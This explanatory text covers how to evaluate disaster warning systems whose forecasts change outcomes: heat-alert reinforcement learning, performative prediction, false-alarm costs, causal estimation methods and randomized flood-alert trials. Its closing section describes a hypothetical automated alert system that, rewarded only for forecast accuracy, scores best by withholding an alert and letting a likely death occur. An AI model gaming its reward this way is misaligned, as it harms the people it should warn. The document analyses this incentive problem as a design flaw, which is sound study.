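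Randomizing the timing of evacuation orders is sometimes acceptable. If a road can carry only one zone's traffic at a time and two zones are in equal danger, drawing lots is a fair way to decide which leaves first. Delaying an order to people who could leave immediately, in order to measure the harm caused by the delay, would be indefensible.

The hardest case is whether to send an order at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving means a loss of 1 unit for a household but avoids a loss of 20 if the danger arrives, and that 80% of households comply. If p is the chance of the larger loss for those who stay, an order has an expected benefit of 0.8(20p − 1) units per household, which is zero when p is 5%. When p is between 4.5% and 5.5%, deciding by lottery loses at most 0.08 units per household compared with the better choice, less than a tenth of the loss from leaving. When p is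 30%, withholding an order loses 4 units per household. Officials could defend a lottery in zones where the risk is close to 5%, but not where it is 30%.

They would also need good evidence that a zone is borderline. In the canyon town where everyone reacts at 5%, choosing randomly between publishing 4.99% and 5% led to deaths because residents who stayed faced a 10% risk.

Officials should not order evacuations where they see no danger to measure the response, since evacuations can kill people, as the one before Hurricane Rita did. Announced drills are safer, though people may behave differently in them than in a real emergency. Nobody can give informed consent while a fire approaches, so an agency would have to agree on the rules of a trial with residents beforehand. It would also have to stop the trial once one option proved better. If residents later discovered that the agency had secretly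 chosen their warnings at random, the loss of trust could outweigh what it had learned.

### Learning when to issue a heat alert

Developers can train a policy, a rule that chooses the action directly, instead of a forecast. Researchers have done this for power shutoffs, and Considine, Nethery and colleagues did it for heat alerts in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Earlier work, including *Machine learning approaches to identify thresholds in a heat-health warning system context* (2021), looked for a heat level above which an agency should warn. Considine and colleagues object that a threshold doesn't account for how many alerts people have just received.

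Their policy decides each day from May to September whether to issue an alert in one US county. It bases the decision on the state, which has two parts:

- **Weather and calendar:** how hot and humid the day is by the county's own standards, how much hotter it is than the previous three days, the day of the summer, and whether it is a weekend.
- **Alert history:** the number of alerts in the past 14 days, whether there was one yesterday, and how many remain in the summer's budget.

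The budget equals the number of alerts that the National Weather Service actually issued in that county that summer, so the policy can only move alerts to different days. The reward is higher when fewer people go to hospital. Considine and colleagues estimate the admission rate as

λ(s) × (1 − a × τ(s))

where s is the state, a is 1 on a day with an alert and 0 otherwise, λ is the rate without an alert, and τ is the share of admissions that an alert prevents. They fitted this model to alerts and hospital records from 761 counties between 2006 and 2016. The records came from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans.

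They could estimate τ because local weather offices had not followed a fixed rule. In the extended version of the study, Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2023) report that 74% of days in the hottest tenth had no alert, while 17% of alerts fell on cooler days. In a talk on the work, Considine and Tec (2024) described the offices' discretion as a source of randomness, but it may not be entirely random. If forecasters warned more readily during a power cut or a large outdoor festival, the data would not include the reason, and alerts would seem less effective than they were.

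The estimates showed alert fatigue, meaning that an alert prevented fewer admissions when it closely followed others. Considine and colleagues then trained policies in simulations of 30 counties, using weather from real summers, and tested them on three summers left out of training. The table shows the estimated results for the whole country.

| Policy, with the same alert budget | Admissions avoided per summer, compared with existing practice |
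|---|---|
| Best learned policy, allowed to warn only on very hot days | 222 |
| Warn above a fixed heat threshold until the budget runs out | 143 |
| Warn on the hottest days, knowing the whole summer in advance | 113 |
| Warn on random days | −64 |
| Same learning method, allowed to warn on any day | −301 |
| The weather service's general guideline for offices without local criteria | −1,388 |

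Without the restriction to very hot days, the learned policies used up their alerts too early in the summer. With the restriction, the best policy improved on existing practice by an estimated 222 admissions, only about 0.03%. The 95% interval runs from −491 to 1,131, so the policy could be worse than existing practice. It could also be no better than the fixed threshold, which is much easier to explain to the public.

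Considine and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement across the 30 counties, but their significance test used each county's average over 1,000 simulations, which leaves out much of the uncertainty about how well alerts work. When they trained the policy on 2006–2013 and tested it on 2014–2016, the typical gain fell to a sixth of its earlier size and was no longer significant. They also trained and scored the policies with the same model of admissions, which they had fitted to every year, including the test years. Testing on later years therefore shows how the policies perform in new weather, but not whether alerts work as the model assumes.

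The best policy issued alerts earlier in the summer than the weather service and in shorter runs, which is consistent with repeated alerts losing their effect. It also chose partly at random. When the researchers made it take the more likely option every day, it issued too few alerts and did worse than existing practice. An agency might struggle to defend leaving alerts to chance. Considine and colleagues suggest showing the policy's probability to a human forecaster and letting the forecaster decide. If some randomness remained, it would provide the comparisons that a fixed rule lacks. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has since used the same task to study agents built on language models.

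### Hospital admissions and deaths

Considine and colleagues counted hospital admissions for conditions less obviously related to heat, such as blood infections and complications of diabetes, and left out heat stroke and fluid disorders. Earlier research had found more admissions for heat stroke and fluid disorders on days with alerts, perhaps because the alerts led people to recognise their symptoms and seek help. A policy rewarded for reducing these admissions might learn not to warn, even if the extra hospital visits were saving lives.

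The best policy would prevent about 2 of every 148 such admissions (1.4%) compared with issuing no alerts. But the model does not allow an alert to increase admissions on the day it goes out, so an estimate of some benefit was almost certain.

The study did not measure deaths, and fewer admissions do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Considine and colleagues cite *Heat Watch/Warning Systems Save Lives*, a 2004 analysis of Philadelphia's system, but say that research on the effectiveness of heat alerts has had mixed results. The number of deaths that heat alerts prevent is therefore still uncertain.

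### When people remember earlier warnings

The heat policy keeps track of the last two weeks of alerts, but trust and experience can last for years. The standard theory of performative prediction leaves this out, because it assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add a memory. In their framework, the new data depend on both the current model θ and the previous data d:

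d′ = Tr(d; θ)

Memory, meaning the effect of past outcomes on later ones, can prevent retraining from settling. In one example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (forecast), and each retraining sets the forecast to the last outcome. If ε is 0.6 and the first outcome is 1, the next outcomes are 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and they keep growing. Without the memory term, they would approach 2.5. A high forecast raises the next outcome directly, and that higher outcome then raises the one after it. For squared error, Brown and colleagues' general guarantee that retraining settles requires ε to be below 0.5, while the theorem without memory allows any ε below 1.

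In other cases, memory stabilizes the forecast. In the canyon town where residents react sharply, retraining made the forecast alternate between 2% and 6.8%. Suppose residents change their habits slowly, so that each season's risk is the average of last season's risk and the risk that the new forecast alone would produce. The forecast then settles at 3.8%, following the same path as when officials moved it only halfway each season.

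Brown and colleagues also study groups that receive information at different speeds, so some still react to an old model after others have adjusted to the new one. Developers can wait until every group has caught up before they retrain. In a simulation with three groups of loan applicants, waiting often reduced the number of retrainings but always took more time overall. If each round were a fire season, a town with three such groups would get a new model every three years.

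When people remember past warnings, developers also have to judge a model by its results after the public has adjusted to it. Brown and colleagues therefore define the best model as the one with the lowest error in the long run. A town that orders evacuations every day might do well in the first season, but by the third nobody might leave. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models. Because such a system may never settle on one model, the paper looks for a sequence of models that no single fixed model would have outperformed on the data that arose.

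Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, apply the idea of memory to flood warnings. In their simulation, a community's preparedness is half memory of past floods and half trust in the warnings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. When a flood arrives after a warning,

remaining damage = full damage × 0.2^preparedness

A fully prepared community suffers 20% of the damage, and one with a preparedness of 0.5 suffers 45%. Memory rises after a damaging flood and then halves about every 25 years. Trust rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood.

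Sawada and colleagues ran the model for 1,000 simulated years with different warning thresholds. If preparedness depended only on memory and acting on a warning cost nothing, the best choice was to warn at the slightest chance of a flood. When preparedness also depended on trust, the best threshold was much higher, even though acting still cost nothing, because each false alarm increased the damage from later floods. They call this increase the implicit cost of a false alarm. Trust mattered most in places with strong flood defences, where floods are too rare to keep memories fresh and forecasters have few chances to show that their warnings are accurate.

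These results depend on assumptions about trust that Sawada and colleagues did not fit to data. If trust rises and falls in equal steps, it will stay close to zero wherever most warnings are false alarms. But the tornado surveys suggest that people notice only some false alarms, and a model that allowed for this would give a lower best threshold. Sawada and colleagues also show that the best threshold rises if false alarms damage trust more than missed floods do.

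### The price of a false alarm

The cost of lost trust can be added to the earlier calculation for borderline zones. An order was worth 0.8(20p − 1) per household. Let T be the future cost of a false alarm, in the same units. The alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so officials should order an evacuation when

0.8(20p − 1) > (1 − p)T

Solving for p gives a threshold of (0.8 + T)/(16 + T). The table also shows the threshold if only 40% of households comply.

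| Future cost of a false alarm, T (all numbers invented) | Threshold at 80% compliance | Threshold at 40% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 15.6% |

Officials need at least a rough estimate of T, because a zone with a 10% risk would receive an order if T were 0.1 but not if it were 1. Suppose one false alarm lowers compliance by one percentage point for each of the next ten orders, and the risk is 20% each time. Every household that stays as a result loses an expected 20 × 0.2 − 1 = 3 units. Averaged over all households, that is 0.03 units per order, or 0.3 over the ten orders, so T is 0.3 and the threshold is 6.7%. If false alarms don't affect later compliance, T is 0 and the threshold stays at 5%. The evidence on the cry-wolf effect is too mixed to determine whether T is closer to 0 or 0.3 for a given town.

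Compliance doesn't affect the threshold when T is zero, because it changes the costs and benefits of an order in the same proportion. When T is positive, lower compliance raises the threshold, because fewer people benefit while the order puts the same amount of trust at risk. An agency that followed this rule after losing the public's trust would warn less often and leave more people in danger. It would have to work to restore compliance as well as adjust its threshold.

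Missed events can also damage trust, which is a reason to warn more readily. If a missed event causes a future loss of M, the threshold becomes (0.8 + T)/(16 + T + M). With T at 1, an M of 8 lowers the threshold from 10.6% to 7.2%.

The rule so far assumes that leaving removes the whole risk. Where it does not, 20p becomes 20 times the reduction in risk, which can be estimated only with a model that predicts the outcome under each action. In the canyon, an order lowers the risk by eight percentage points and is worth 0.8 × (1.6 − 1) = 0.48 units per household. When T is 0.1, the expected cost of a false alarm is only 0.09. In the village and the hamlet, the reduction is worth less than the cost of leaving. If officials instead compared last season's recorded risks of 2%, 4% and 12% with the 5.6% threshold, they would evacuate only the hamlet.

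## How can a warning system be evaluated when its success removes the evidence?

An agency that has set a threshold for its evacuation orders will want to know whether the orders work. It needs separate measures of whether the danger arrives, whether people act on the message, and whether leaving makes them safer, because a single score cannot cover all three.

| Question | Measure | Canyon town, 100 warned days (all numbers invented) |
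|---|---|---|
| Was the hazard forecast right? | The stated chance of the hazard, compared with how often it arrived | Stated chance 12%; fire reached the town on 10 days |
| Did people respond? | The share who left, minus the share who would have left anyway | 100% minus 0% |
| Did the warning reduce harm? | Deadly days with the warning, compared with deadly days without it | 2 instead of 10 |

An agency can check the hazard forecast against its own records. The four-cell table of hits and false alarms works for this, as long as "the event" means the hazard. To measure response and harm, the agency also has to estimate what would have happened without the warning.

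Where crews may have changed the fire, evaluators can score predictions of things crews cannot affect, such as the wind or the dryness of the vegetation.

### Earthquakes, where the hazard cannot react

People's responses to an earthquake alert do not change how the ground moves, so evaluators can score the hazard forecast without accounting for feedback. Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses the motion sensors in phones to detect the first waves of an earthquake, then warns people farther away. According to Harvard's earth science department (Harvard EPS, 2026), the system works only after an earthquake has begun, rather than predicting it, and relies on phone and internet signals travelling faster than seismic waves.

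*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that Android's earthquake warning system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month over three years and sent alerts in 98 countries. Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (2025) mentions only a handful of false alarms in the first few years.

Evaluators need to score timing as well as detection, because a correct alert can still come too late. In a survey of more than 1.5 million users, 36% said the alert came before they noticed any shaking, 28% during the shaking and 23% afterwards, according to Scimex's *Android's quake detection provides early warning for a third of users*.

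*Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the system's alerts for a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in 2025. The system detected the earthquake 5.31 seconds after it began and alerted over 16 million users. The paper reports 90% true positives and 99% precision, so about 1% of the alerts were false alarms. The median warning time was 56 seconds for weak shaking, which rarely hurts anyone. People near the source were in more danger and had less warning.

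False earthquake alerts are also easier to diagnose than false evacuation alarms, because a warning cannot prevent an earthquake. On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert, the early warning system run by the US Geological Survey (USGS), reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to five seismometers. Communication faults produced false readings from three of them, the fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up city noise. ShakeAlert's operations lead, Robert de Groot, told KQED that the system had sometimes alerted too many people before, but had never sent a completely false alert of this kind.

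A warning system's score depends on what counts as a correct alert. In June 2026 more than a million people in northern California received an alert about an earthquake in Mendocino County, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). The alert gave a magnitude of 6.0, and the preliminary measurement was 5.6. Barmann (2026), in *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, wrote that people in San Francisco did not feel much. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) explains that the system sends alerts wherever it expects at least "weak" shaking. An alert received in Oakland was therefore correct if the system is scored on detecting earthquakes, but a false alarm if it is scored on predicting dangerous shaking.

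The score also depends on which estimate evaluators use, because these systems revise their estimates every second. In August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, sent out an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Sichuan that turned out to be 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) gives the laboratory's estimates: 7.7 after five seconds, 6.4 after six and 3.7 after seven, settling at 3.9. The estimate that caused panic was 3.0 too high, although the final one was only 0.8 too low. Evaluators should score the estimate that people received. They should also record how long a mistake went uncorrected, as AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) does for a magnitude 9.9 alert that Japan withdrew after eight minutes.

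Even a hazard that a warning cannot change, such as a tornado, may go unrecorded. In a student paper on US tornado warnings, Holiday found that warnings were confirmed less often in sparsely populated areas. This may be because fewer people are there to see a tornado or report its damage. If so, some warnings counted as false alarms in those areas were correct.

Accurate detection does not show that an earthquake alert prevented injuries, because someone who took cover might have been unhurt anyway. In the Android survey, 84% of respondents said they would trust the system more next time, but their trust does not show whether the alerts made them safer.

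### Warnings that seem to do harm

Comparing harm in places that officials warned with harm in places they did not can make a good warning system look harmful, because officials mostly warn places that are already in danger.

Suppose the county around the canyon town divides its land into evacuation zones and keeps one record, called a zone-day, for each zone on each day. A zone-day is fatal if the fire kills someone in that zone on that day.

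| Danger forecast (all numbers invented) | Warned zone-days | Of these, fatal | Unwarned zone-days | Of these, fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Low | 100 | 0 (0%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Total | 180 | 4 (2.2%) | 920 | 13 (1.4%) |

At each level of danger, warned zones had a lower share of fatal days than unwarned ones. Their overall share was higher because 44% of the warned zone-days were high-danger, compared with 2% of the unwarned ones.

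To correct for this, analysts can apply the rates at each danger level to the whole county, which had 100 high-danger and 1,000 low-danger zone-days. If officials had warned every zone, about 5% of the high-danger days and none of the low-danger days would have been fatal, or 5 out of 1,100 (0.45%). If they had warned none, 20% of the high-danger days and 1% of the low-danger days would have been fatal, or 30 out of 1,100 (2.7%).

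Officials actually warned only some zones, and 17 zone-days were fatal. By this estimate, their warnings prevented 13 fatal zone-days.

### Inverse propensity weighting

When zones differ in many features, not just two levels of danger, analysts cannot fill in a table for every combination. Inverse propensity weighting gives the same answer without the table. The propensity, e(x), is the chance that officials warn a zone with features x. In the county it is 80% for high-danger zones and 10% for low-danger ones. Analysts weight each record by one divided by the chance of the decision officials made.

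| Zone-days (all numbers invented) | Fatal | Chance of that decision | Weight | Weighted fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger, warned | 4 | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |
| Low danger, warned | 0 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| High danger, unwarned | 4 | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Low danger, unwarned | 9 | 90% | 1.11 | 10 |

An unwarned high-danger zone-day has a weight of 5 because it stands for five high-danger zone-days, four of which officials warned. Let A be 1 for a warned zone-day and 0 otherwise, let Y be 1 if it was fatal and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of zone-days. The two estimates are

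risk if all are warned = (1/N) × sum of A × Y / e(x)

risk if none are warned = (1/N) × sum of (1 − A) × Y / (1 − e(x))

These again give 5/1,100 and 30/1,100. For a real county, analysts would estimate e(x) with a model of how officials decide, such as a logistic regression.

The method fails when officials warn every dangerous zone, as a careful agency would. The propensity is then 100%, so there are no unwarned high-danger zone-days to weight, and their weight would be 1/0. Without further assumptions, the share of zone-days that would be fatal if nobody were warned could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the high-danger ones were fatal, to 10%, if all of them were.

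A few exceptions barely help. If officials warned 99 of the 100 high-danger zone-days, the remaining one would have a weight of 100. The estimate for a county without warnings would be 10% if somebody died in that zone that day and 0.9% if nobody did.

Even the original table has only 20 unwarned high-danger zone-days. Four of them were fatal, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk of about 6% to 44%. The evidence for low-danger zones is also weak. If the risk were 1% per zone-day, 100 zone-days would pass without a death more than a third of the time, so the absence of deaths after a warning may not reflect any benefit.

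Analysts must also group zones by the danger forecast from before the warning. If they grouped zones by how much land burned, a zone that crews saved after the warning would be counted as low-danger, and the comparison would leave out part of the benefit.

Weighting corrects only for factors in the records. If officials left 20 high-danger zones unwarned because the road out was already on fire, those zones would have had more deaths with or without a warning, and the estimate would overstate the benefit of warnings. The Ukrainian estimate of prevented casualties has a similar weakness. A better comparison requires some zones to go without a warning, or without an improved one, for reasons unrelated to the danger.

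### When new equipment arrives in stages

Agencies rarely install new equipment everywhere at once, and the delay can provide that comparison. In the 1990s the US National Weather Service installed Doppler radar, which shows how wind moves inside a storm, at one forecast office after another. To measure the radar's effect, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, the economists who later studied false alarms and tornado deaths, divided tornadoes from 1986 to 1999 by whether the local office had its radar yet (Phys.org, 2005).

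Live Science's *Tornado Deaths on Decline* reports that the share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, the average warning time rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes, and deaths fell by nearly half.

Comparing deaths before and after the radar arrived would have included the effects of every other change in that decade, such as better medical care. But offices received the radar at different times, so in the same year some tornadoes struck areas with it and others struck areas without it. As an invented example, suppose deaths per 100 tornadoes fall from 10 to 5 in areas that get the radar, and from 10 to 8 over the same years in areas still waiting for it. The radar then accounts for three of the five fewer deaths per 100 tornadoes.

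This works only if deaths would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups of areas. If the weather service first equipped offices in areas where towns were also building shelters, analysts would credit the radar with lives the shelters saved. Better radar might also help forecasters find and record more weak tornadoes, which would lower the number of deaths per tornado without saving anyone. Analysts therefore have to compare tornadoes of similar strength.

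The study measures the radar's overall effect, including the effects of more warnings, earlier warnings and any change in how much people trusted them. A government needs this estimate when deciding whether to buy the equipment, but it does not show how much a single warning achieves.

A county could plan a comparison between towns with and without sirens. If it could afford sirens for only four towns a year, it could draw lots for the order. Every town would get its siren as soon as the budget allowed, and because the order was random, the towns still waiting would not be systematically safer or more dangerous than those that already had one.

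### Across the edge of a warning

The edge of a warned area can allow the same kind of comparison as a cut-off in forecast risk. Simmons and Sutter (2008) used a broad version of this comparison in *The societal impact of the tornado warning process*, testing whether tornadoes were less dangerous inside areas where forecasters had issued a watch, a notice that storms are likely to form.

Comparing whole areas has the same problem as the county table, because forecasters issue watches where they expect the worst storms. Comparing only places just inside and just outside the edge of a warned area reduces the difference in danger. This works best when the edge follows an administrative boundary that storms cross freely, such as a county line. An evacuation zone that ends at a motorway is a poor choice for this comparison because the motorway may also stop the fire.

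Warnings also reach people outside the warned zone. In an invented example, an order raises the share of households that leave from 40% to 70%, but half the households just outside the zone hear about it and react the same way. Then 55% of the households just outside leave, and comparing households inside and outside the zone gives an effect of 15 percentage points instead of 30. Comparing households farther from the zone's edge would reduce this problem but make the danger on the two sides less similar.

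### A randomised trial of Google's flood alerts

The most relevant randomised trial of AI warnings is in Bihar, a flood-prone state in India. *Evaluating the Impact of a Flood Forecasting Initiative* (Jagnani, Nevo and Pande, 2021) describes how Google's model there combines satellite images, an elevation map, and river measurements and forecasts to predict where water will spread. Google then sends alerts to Android phones in the area.

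Few people could receive the alerts. In a 2019 survey of 81 flooded villages, only about one person in five used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. The economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande therefore set out to test whether local volunteers could pass the alerts on.

Jagnani and Pande (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, describe the design of a trial covering 319 panchayats, local governments that each include two to five villages. A computer assigned 160 of them to have volunteers, who spread each alert by loudspeaker, phone call, text message and door-to-door visits. The other 159 had none. Google sent its phone alerts to both groups.

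The early results come from a survey of 634 households in 119 panchayats after the 2022 flood season. Compared with the group without volunteers:

- Households received 2.37 more alerts on average, an increase of 290%, which implies that the other group received fewer than one each.
- They were 27% more likely to receive any alert.
- They were 46.5% more likely to receive one before the water arrived.
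- They were 57% more likely to report receiving highly accurate alerts.

Better forecasts cannot explain the last result, since both groups had the same forecasts. Households with volunteers probably had more alerts to judge, or trusted a warning from a neighbour more than one from a phone.

J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households in the volunteer group were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood. This is encouraging, but the result covers only part of the sample, so it is weaker evidence than a result for the whole sample would be.

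The trial therefore gives more evidence on some of these questions than on others. On the hazard, Jagnani and Pande report in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems* that daily satellite images confirmed the alerts were accurate. People's responses do not distort that check, because moving cattle to higher ground does not change where it floods. On the response, the surveys suggest that volunteers help. On harm, Jagnani and Pande wrote that they did not yet know whether the system saved lives and property, and J-PAL lists those results as forthcoming.

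The trial measures what volunteers add to the phone alerts. Every panchayat had access to Google's forecasts, so even the final results will not show how much the forecasts themselves help. This design avoided withholding flood warnings from anyone, and it suits a place where the main obstacle was delivering them.

Jagnani and Pande assigned whole panchayats because neighbours share news of a flood. This reduces the amount of information each household provides. If a survey covers m households in each panchayat, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the effective sample is smaller by a factor of

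1 + (m − 1)ρ

The researchers planned to follow about 6,000 households, roughly 19 in each panchayat. If ρ were 0.1 (an invented value), the factor would be 2.8, and the survey would be as informative as one of about 2,100 unrelated households. Deaths are so rare that a sample of that size may be too small to detect a difference.

### Trials of what follows a forecast

A forecast can also trigger help instead of a message. In 2024 the charity GiveDirectly used Google's flood forecasts to decide when to send money to people in Kogi, Nigeria. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) reports that 3,250 people received $105 before the flood peaked, and that all 53 communities it had chosen were flooded. The flooding of all 53 is good evidence that the charity chose places at risk, but it does not show how many other communities the method missed.

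Recipients' weekly income reportedly more than doubled, and the share facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. But GiveDirectly had no comparison group, and incomes and food supplies may rise after a flood without any help. Recipients also received a second payment of $210. The figures therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the money, let alone from sending it early.

GiveDirectly paused payments in two districts to check identities, so about 1,400 people received their money three days after the peak. This accidentally created a small comparison, but two districts are too few to separate the effect of the delay from other local differences.

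*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of the timing of cash aid in Bangladesh and Nepal. Some households received cash within days of a flood and others received the same amount months later. Faster payment improved food security and psychological well-being overall. Because every household got the money, the researchers could compare the two groups without denying help to anyone.

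GiveDirectly planned a larger trial of more than 100,000 families in northern Bangladesh for 2026, according to Rest of World. It would compare cash before a flood, cash afterwards, a warning alone and no help from the project. Comparing the last two groups would come closest to isolating the effect of a flood warning, provided that families who get no help do not hear the warning from others.

### Why accuracy after deployment does not prove benefit

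Trials are slow and expensive, so many organisations monitor a model's accuracy instead. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a medical prediction model can harm patients and still remain accurate, or even become more accurate.

Their example concerns radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit, so they die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate than before.

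The usual measure of how well a model ranks cases is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the ranking is perfect.

The table uses invented numbers for the cancer example, the canyon town and the village on open ground. Before the model, the hospital treated every patient and the county issued no warnings. Afterwards, the hospital treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, and the county evacuates only the canyon town.

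| All numbers invented | Before the model | After the model | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 survive | 60 survive | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40 survive | 20 survive | | |
| Canyon town, 100 high-danger days | 10 with a death | 2 with a death | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Village, 100 high-danger days | 4 with a death | 4 with a death | | |

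An agency that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful cancer model and withdraw the useful wildfire model. The cancer model's AUC rises while 20 more patients die, and the wildfire model's AUC falls below the level of guessing while the evacuations prevent deaths on eight days.

Evaluators who know the earlier policy can learn something from whether the AUC rises or falls. If officials previously warned nobody and now warn the places at highest risk, a fall suggests that the warnings help and a rise suggests that they do harm. But van Amsterdam and colleagues derive this for a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy that treated everyone alike. They also assume that nothing else has changed, whereas in practice the AUC may fall because the model works badly in new conditions.

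Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on records from before its use and remains calibrated in use, it has made no difference to outcomes. Suppose a model gives the canyon a 10% risk, and that was correct before anyone acted on it. If 10% is still correct afterwards, the risk has not changed, so officials either did nothing new or acted without effect. A model that saves lives must be miscalibrated on at least one of the two sets of records. The theorem applies to a single forecast that does not depend on what officials do. A model that forecasts a 10% risk without an evacuation order and 2% with one can be correct in both periods.

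Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning which doctors have access to the model, then comparing their patients' outcomes. For wildfires, a state could randomly choose which counties' emergency managers see a new model first. This would test the whole warning process, including whether officials understand the forecast and whether it changes their decisions. Nobody would have to withhold an order, because managers without the model would continue to warn people as they already do.

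### Judging epidemic models that changed policy

Some warnings affect a whole country at once, which leaves no unwarned group for comparison. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections in which Covid-19 patients would need far more critical care beds than Britain had. The government changed its strategy immediately. Deaths then stayed well below the number projected without strict measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

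van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that this criticism confuses a prediction with a projection. A prediction concerns what will actually happen. A projection concerns what would happen under stated assumptions, such as no change in policy. By influencing the government, the model affected which of its projections came closest to reality, but that did not make the others wrong. "10% if nobody leaves" is a projection in the same sense, and a successful evacuation does not refute it.

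Evaluators can instead check the projection for the policy the government adopted. This is fairer but still difficult, because many people reduced their contacts before any rule required it. The Imperial model included a number for how well social distancing works. That number depended partly on how seriously people took the threat, so the model's own publicity may have changed it.

Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging models by their effects as well as their accuracy. They compare a modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably have a heart attack within ten years unless he changes his habits. If the patient changes them and stays well, nobody thinks worse of the doctor. The comparison is persuasive partly because research on many other patients shows that smoking and inactivity are dangerous. A model of a new epidemic, or of a fire in one canyon, has much less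 evidence of that kind to support it.

Judging models by their effects could also reward exaggeration. Van Basshuysen and colleagues try to prevent this with a rule against "wishful modelling", under which people may consider a model's effects when they look back on it, but not when they build, choose or deploy it. The rule keeps forecasts honest, but it is hard to follow fully, because an agency that learns from an evaluation that a model reduced deaths will want to use it again. Reusing the model is consistent with the rule's purpose if the benefit came from better information or a clearer message rather than from overstating the danger.

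The proposal also does not solve the measurement problem. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to assess what would have happened otherwise, and they leave open how to weigh good effects against poor accuracy.

### What an agency should publish

Outsiders can evaluate a warning only if the agency publishes the forecast and the reasons for the decision, preferably before anyone knows the outcome. After the false ShakeAlert warning, members of Congress wrote to the USGS to ask about the criteria for sending alerts (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). The USGS explained the technical causes 40 days after the error. An agency could publish its criteria in advance and report on every warning, including those that seemed to go well.

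| What to publish | When | Entry for the canyon town (all details invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard forecast | Before the outcome | 12% chance that fire reaches the town by 8 p.m. |
| Expected harm under each decision | Before the outcome | 10% risk of a death if people stay, 2% if they leave |
| Rule for the decision | Before the fire season | Order an evacuation if it would lower the risk by at least 5 percentage points |
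| Message, time and area | When officials send it | Full text, 2:10 p.m., map of the zone |
| Delivery | Within days | 91% of phones in the zone received the alert |
| Hazard and firefighting | Within weeks | Fire stopped 2 km away; crews had cleared a line there |
| Response | Within weeks | 1,050 of 1,200 cars left, 90 of them before the order |
| Harm, including harm from leaving | Within weeks | No deaths; one injury in a road accident |
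| Errors and their causes | When known | Alert also reached a village outside the zone |

The entry on firefighting shows residents how narrowly they avoided harm and shows analysts that crews affected where the fire stopped. Counting early departures separately keeps the agency from claiming credit for people who left before the evacuation order.

The agency should publish the same forecasts for days and zones without a warning as for those with one. Where it decided at random whether to warn, it should also publish the probability of a warning, so that analysts don't have to estimate it.

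No agency can determine how many lives a single warning saved, so the entry for each warning should not include that number. An annual report can give an estimate for all the warnings together, with a range and the comparison used to produce it. For the invented county, the estimate would be 13 fatal zone-days prevented. The uncertainty from having only 20 unwarned high-danger zone-days would by itself give a range of about 2 to 32.

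## What should a forecaster be rewarded for if its forecast can move the outcome?

Suppose a severe fire is approaching the canyon town, and an automated system decides whether to send an alert. It also forecasts the chance that somebody will die, and its developers reward it only for the accuracy of that forecast, measured by squared error. A death is 98% likely without an alert and 50% likely with one.

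| Decision (all numbers invented) | Chance of a death | Most accurate forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 98% | 98% | 0.02 |
| Alert | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The system scores far better by staying silent, because a near-certain death is easier to predict than an even chance of one. If it stayed silent, even a poor forecast of 60% would have an expected error of 0.16, which is lower than that of a perfect forecast after an alert.

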